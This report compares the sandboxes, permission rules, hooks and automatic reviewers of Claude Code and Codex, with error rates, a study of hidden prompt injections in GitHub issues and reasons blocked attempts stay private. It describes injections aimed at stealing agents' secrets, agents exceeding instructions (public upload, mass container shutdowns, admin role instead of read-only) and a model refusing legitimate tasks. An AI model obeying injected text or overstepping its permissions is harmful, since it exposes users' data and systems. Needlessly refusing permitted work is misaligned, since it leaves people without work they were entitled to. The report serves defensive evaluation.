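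Claude Code's optional sandbox restricts file and network access for shell commands and every program they start. The operating system enforces these limits however the agent words a command, whereas permission rules for shell commands depend on the wording. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program. But according to a University of Vermont guide, the sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file reader, which only the permission rules restrict. It also doesn't cover calls to MCP tools, so a rule, a hook or a reviewer has to catch a call that sends data to a malicious server.

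### How Codex decides

By default, Codex works in a sandbox. It can read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, but has no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask for approval. In the usual setting, it asks before acting outside the sandbox. A stricter setting also requires approval for commands outside a trusted set, and a third turns off approval prompts.

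Codex's written rules can allow a command to run outside the sandbox, require a prompt first or forbid it. If several rules match, the strictest applies, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Codex also has hooks, but OpenAI's *Hooks* calls them "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because the agent can often do the same work through another tool. If a hook returns a response that Codex doesn't support, Codex reports an error and lets the call continue.

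By default, Codex sends approval requests to the user. With Auto-review switched on, it sends most of them to a second Codex agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer evaluates only requests that would otherwise have needed a person's approval, so anything the sandbox permits runs without review. The reviewer receives the conversation and relevant tool results, which gives it more context than Claude Code's classifier but also means an attacker's text can reach it.

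| Part of the check | Claude Code | Codex | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Deny, ask, allow | Forbid, prompt, allow | Fixed code |
| Hooks | Optional | Optional | The user's own code, or sometimes a model in Claude Code |
| Sandbox | Optional | On by default | The operating system |
| Approval prompt | Used in manual mode and for some calls in auto mode | Used by default at the sandbox boundary | A person |
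| Automatic reviewer | On by default in interactive sessions | Optional | A model |

Shipped checks of this kind have had implementation flaws.

### What MCP requires of clients

The 2025 MCP specification has two firm requirements for the software that connects an agent to a server. The software must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and it must not trust a server's annotations about its tools unless it trusts the server. Most of the more practical duties are only recommendations. These include showing the user a tool's inputs, asking for confirmation of sensitive operations, validating results before passing them to the model, and keeping a log of tool use.

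The consent requirement doesn't specify that a person must approve each call separately, so a developer could argue that a user who chooses auto mode has consented to every call the classifier approves.

Codex always requires approval for an MCP tool that its server has annotated as destructive. This protects users when an honest server offers dangerous tools, but a malicious server can omit the annotation.

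### What an approval is worth

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most prompts concern safe commands, which an attentive user would also approve, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves a higher share, about 99%.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers complete coding work. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

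If a policy referred every dangerous call to people like these testers, 13.6% of the calls would be blocked, so "ask" would be much closer to "allow" than to "deny". Adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is therefore only part of the problem, since they missed most of the commands even early on. They had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was deciding whether to replace these prompts with its own product.

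Another drawback of permission prompts is that users turn them off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks entirely or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which in practice permits almost anything.

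Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts without relying on anyone's judgement. Inventive HQ, a technology consultancy, reports secondhand that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask in three.

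Fewer prompts should make each one more useful, but the tester experiment suggests that this benefit is limited. An 84% cut would reduce 50 prompts to eight, and testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. People may pay more attention when an interruption is rare and clearly important. For example, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, although they may be objecting to a plan's quality rather than its safety.

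### How often the reviewing models are wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published error rates for the models that replace the permission prompt. The March figures for Claude Code below come from gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's first evaluation.

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, March: 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
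| Claude Code, March: 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August: the commands shown to the testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August: synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | 7% |
| Codex, April: synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex, April: synthetic injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
| Codex, April: the same test with deletion and tampering included | 9.8% |

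The only test in the table that used real cases has the highest rate. Its 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The last two rows show how much a result depends on which attacks are counted. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were actions too minor to block, so the real difference may be smaller.

Anthropic could have chosen a stricter classifier by using only the first stage of its system. In March, that stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, compared with 0.4% for the full system, a difference of about 810 calls. But it missed only 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and 1.8% of the synthetic thefts, while the full system missed roughly three times as many.

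Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, measured whole products with the reviewer on and off. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero for Claude Code is weak evidence about its classifier, because the models almost never fell for these attacks anyway. The Codex figures are more informative. Successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720, so the approval mode prevented about 69% of them, assuming the model attempted harm equally often in both conditions. This is far below the reviewer's catch rate in OpenAI's own injection tests. One possible reason is that some harmful calls never reached the reviewer, because Trajectory Labs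 used browser tools connected through MCP. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the tester experiment, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

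### Real attacks on GitHub

None of these figures measures how often outsiders try to attack agents. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for attempts on GitHub, where developers host code and discuss changes to it. Anyone with an account can post a bug report there, and many projects now use agents to read, sort and sometimes act on the reports.

Nakibly and Babo collected every public GitHub issue and proposed code change posted between June and September 2026, and added older posts and comments from an archive, 142.7 million items in all. They looked for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent receives in the raw text. Two language models, one after the other, selected likely instructions to AI, leaving 13,141 items. Nakibly and Babo then removed text that came from projects' own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251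 items by hand.

Researchers found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI, but only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items scanned. Most of the rest came from projects coordinating or configuring their own agents. Manual review was essential because only 32 of the 1,019 items that a second model had labelled as attacks were actual attacks.

In 24 of the 43 cases, the attackers addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and in nine they named that agent's tools or output fields. The most common goal was to steal the agent's credentials or other secrets. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an injection worked.

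Nakibly and Babo tested each attack on five models to estimate whether it could succeed. Each model had a short system prompt for the kind of agent under attack and four mock tools, which let the researchers record its calls without executing them. They repeated every case with the HTML comments removed.

| Model | Attacks followed, out of 43 | No answer returned | Injection pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
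| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed eight of the 43 attacks (19%), seven fully and one in part. Eleven of the attacks were copies of one bait issue from a single account, and Luna followed none of them. Counting those copies as one attack raises its rate to 24%. Companies often choose small, fast models for agents that run on every new bug report, so the most vulnerable of the five is also a likely choice.

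Opus resisted every attack, but in about half the cases it gave no answer, so it didn't do the legitimate task either. In six cases, it still gave no answer after the researchers removed the hidden text.

These rates count only what each model attempted in a single response. A model that started with a harmless step might have done harm later, while a real project's harness might have warned the model or blocked its call. The same model can also behave differently in different clients. In four of its eight failures, Luna applied labels that the attacker wanted. An agent that sorts bug reports needs permission to add labels, so a rule that checked only which tool the agent chose would have allowed those calls.

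Removing the HTML comments eliminated all eight successes. That filter is fixed code and easy to apply, but it would also delete the hidden notes that many projects now use to coordinate their agents. Nakibly and Babo suggest removing such text only when an outsider wrote it.

None of the attacks described in the study was split into fragments. This is only weak evidence that nobody splits attacks, because the models evaluated each item separately and would probably miss a well-made fragment. The study also covered only hidden text, and an attacker has little need to hide a fragment that seems harmless when read alone.

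### Actions that a check stopped

Anthropic describes three actions that the auto mode classifier blocked inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
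- A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

In these real cases, the model had decided to act and the check blocked the action. They show that a check can catch an agent's own mistakes, but because none involved an attacker, they provide no evidence about prompt injection, whether the injected instructions are whole or split.

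A vendor's demonstration, such as CrowdStrike's in September 2026, shows that a product can block an attack but not how often it does, because the vendor chooses the attack and which run to show.

Counts of blocked calls are hard to interpret too. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its auto mode sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked call, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that rate. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, a session of 26 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Someone would have to examine the blocked calls to find out how many were dangerous.

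### Why blocked attempts stay private

Most records of blocked calls never leave the organisation that runs the agent. Codex can log whether each call was approved or denied, but this logging is off by default. An organisation that turns it on sends the records to its own systems. The logs may contain source code and customers' data, which makes them hard to share. Publishing them could also help attackers learn which calls a policy allows.

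Companies are under little pressure to publish data on blocked calls. A theft may force a company to notify customers or repair systems, whereas a blocked call usually costs it nothing. Often nobody investigates the block, so the company may not know whether the block stopped an attack or interrupted ordinary work.

Public reports of successful attacks can make checks seem weaker than they are, because they leave out the attacks that were blocked. If a company's checks stop 99 of 100 attacks and it reports only the one that succeeds, its public record is the same as that of a company with no checks that was attacked once. Vendors' accounts make checks seem stronger than they are, because a company selling a check has an incentive to publicise its best blocks and keep quiet about its misses. Neither kind of record includes successful thefts that nobody notices.
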